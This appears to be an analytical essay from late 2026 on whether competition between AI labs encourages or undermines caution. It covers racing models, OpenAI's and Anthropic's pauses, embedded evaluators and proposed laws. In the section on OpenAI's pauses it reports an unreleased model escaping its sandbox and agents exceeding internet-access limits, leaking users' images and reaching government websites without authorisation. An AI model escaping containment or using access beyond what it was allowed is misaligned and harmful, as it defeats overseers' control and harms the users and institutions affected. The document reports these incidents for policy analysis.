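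| Effective hazard | Which patterns are stable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never stops racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing.

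Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing also requires that safety not already be too far behind. If it is, the leader loses too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that delay revealing new models. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead before the rival can respond. With *g* at 0.5, a four-month delay between developing a model and revealing it would allow a hidden lead worth two months of racing. In the middle range, pacing can therefore break down if the delay is too long. The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the danger. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and the other numbers in the example are unchanged, that delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

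Knowledge of rivals has opposite effects in the two models. In the 2013 model, a team that learns how close its rivals are can only respond by taking fewer precautions. In the 2026 model, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that would gain by racing in secret has less reason to race openly. The 2026 assumption is closer to how labs behave now. The 2013 assumption may apply again near the end of a race, if a lab believes that the winner will no longer have to worry about how the others respond.

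Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh. Dasdan argues that each lab does better by continuing development, whatever the others do, and that AI lacks the conditions that let repeated dealings sustain cooperation, such as labs being able to see exactly what their rivals are doing. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but several short ones took place in 2026.

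No one has measured the hazard for real labs, so it is unknown which of the theory's ranges they are in. In the theory, firms also count a disaster only as lost profit. A firm that also cared about harm to others would slow down at a lower level of danger.

### Testing and blocking a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer in a test of whether models make up facts. A company has a motive to look hard for faults in a competitor's product, so rivalry probably made the testing better. But neither company could delay the other's releases, and the exercise depended on both agreeing to it.

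No lab in the cases from 2025 and 2026 stopped a rival from training or releasing a model that it considered dangerous. Labs do block one another to protect their own work, for instance with the defences against distillation that reportedly slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports stronger measures of this kind, as well as limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Such measures reduce a rival's capability but don't make it more careful. In the 2013 model they could still help a little, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions.

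### Promises with conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition played a part in this change, since the new condition refers to competitors.

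In June Anthropic made a different pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That description is fair, given that the field has at least six companies. But the pledge could also be sincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm would prefer to slow down with its rival but would lose by doing so alone.

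### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused alone more than once. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) adds that the company was also slowing releases. The pause in training its latest models for deployment lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The company began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

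A second pause followed in September, after more incidents, and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. In one incident, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, an agent doing a search task found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service. Users' images leaked as a result. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. In the same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

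OpenAI's own agents prompted all of this, and apparently no rival did. Competition meant that OpenAI lost more by pausing. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

It isn't clear when the second pause ended. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report on OpenAI's statement of 30 November, still calls the pause's status uncertain. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, so either it had resumed at least part of the work or it had nearly finished that model before it stopped. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't tell how much the pause slowed the company.

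### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its largest step was to postpone pretraining its next frontier model from November until January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January.

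Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but safety work is exempt.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic used the time to move staff from building capabilities to compliance, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of engineers had already moved, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fudenberg and Koh assume that no firm can change the speed at which safety advances. If a pause lets a lab move staff to safety work, it does more good than their model allows for.

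*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because of early recursive self-improvement. The second is OpenAI's accident, the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if it had caused that attack. So Anthropic seems to have become more careful because of a rival's accident rather than pressure from that rival. A single project with no competitors would have had only its own accidents to learn from.

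Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, ahead of listing its shares in November. It said there that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model better against theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that the company presented the same fact to the public a month later as leadership on safety.

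A six-week delay can be a real sacrifice for one company and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

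Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout a takeoff, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are midpoints of very wide ranges.

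### What rivals did in the meantime

| 2026 | Held back | Released or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run | OpenAI: the largest run, on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5. Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
| October | Anthropic: start of pretraining for its next model | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users |
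| November | Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra. Google: Gemini 4 Neon |

Google gained the most ground during these months. Its head of AI, Demis Hassabis, had also said he supported pacing, but the company released four models in seven weeks and briefly took first place. The pauses probably don't explain this, since Google must have begun work on those models well before OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Both companies were also ahead of Google again by the end of November. The setback from Anthropic's delay would appear only when its next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

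An earlier case shows more clearly how a rival can catch up. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at cyberattacks, to the public in April. Anthropic's caution therefore delayed most users' access to that level of ability only until April, though it kept Mythos from them until June.

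This pattern partly resembles the pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or near the front when they held back, while Google, which had been months behind, hurried to catch up. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower slows down once it catches up, whereas Google released another frontier model three weeks after reaching first place in late October.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which was further behind, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He added that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position was roughly that a lab should hold itself back when it has a reason to, without any agreement. Meta's delay is another case of a company acting alone, and Zuckerberg did not attribute it to a rival.

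### Commitments that spread

The best evidence that competition can make labs more careful is a promise that one lab copied from another. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. They check whether a company follows its own safety practices and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

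Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In this case a rival caused the change, or at least its timing. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace AI development, so it might have made some commitment anyway.

Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding them would make pacing harder, because rivals would take longer to find out how far a lab had got.

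Amodei calls his explanation for why good practices spread the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The same can happen with customers and the press. Competition would then encourage care, though more through the market for staff than through the market for AI. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and recruits have a reason to tell a new employer what it likes to hear.

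Zvi makes that objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, along with a larger one, that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which pushes other labs to move faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks the example is worth it. Zvi considers the standard Anthropic sets far too low to justify the extra speed.

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help. This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement that it had found no sustained doubling.

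But Zvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets, and protecting them makes full access expensive and awkward. So competition helped the promise spread from one lab to the other, but then limited how far both labs acted on it. Partial access can still help, because evaluators who see some of a lab's unreleased work shorten the time the lab could race unnoticed.

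OpenAI published an essay on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second one. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improve. They also proposed that labs show adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They argued that common standards would stop more cautious companies from falling behind.

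OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The company published figures on its own progress and, Zvi notes, called on other labs to do the same. If they did, each lab would know more about the others' progress before release. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The published figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

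### Agreements and laws

By early December 2026, no frontier labs had announced a joint agreement to slow down. Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since courts and regulators are generally suspicious of agreements among rivals to limit what they produce.

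Some of the demand for coordination has come from staff. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of competing frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI. The statement did not commit the companies to anything.

The closest the labs have come to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It deals more with how companies supervise their work than with how fast they go, which may be why Meta could sign it two weeks after Zuckerberg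 argued against a slowdown. The government brought the companies together, so the accord is weak evidence of what they would have agreed to on their own.

Rivalry between countries has made binding rules harder to pass. Abiri gives examples from 2025, when politicians and companies argued that regulation would let China take the lead. OpenAI warned the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said was needed to win the race, but the ban never became law.

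By November 2026 Amodei was arguing for federal legislation because he thought only a law could ensure that every company complied. His proposals include risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's essay did not mention government involvement. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objecting that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulators. Le Pogam also thinks that if only large companies can afford to follow the rules, they can use them to keep others out. An established lab could gain from such a law even if the law made everyone safer, so Amodei's support for it doesn't show how much his company would give up for safety.

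### How much of the care came from competition

Competitors clearly weakened one important promise, the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. They also gave labs more to lose from every pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic still paused, so competition has not made restraint impossible. OpenAI acted after its own agents had caused harm, and Anthropic partly because of what had happened at OpenAI. The pauses are therefore better evidence that accidents make labs careful than that rivals do.

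Having several labs has helped because companies have learned from one another's accidents and come under pressure to match one another's commitments. The effect of that pressure seems to depend on how much a commitment demands of the company matching it. OpenAI matched the promise of evaluators almost at once, before either company had worked out what full access would involve. When Anthropic announced its training delay and its waiting period, OpenAI replied with a proposal for common standards and pointed to the pause it had already made.

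Anthropic's pretraining is due to start in January 2027. If a rival had agreed to delay a training run in exchange, and evaluators inside both companies could confirm it, this would be the first clear case of two labs restraining each other, with both giving something up. So far each lab has decided alone when to stop, what counts as stopping, and when to start again.
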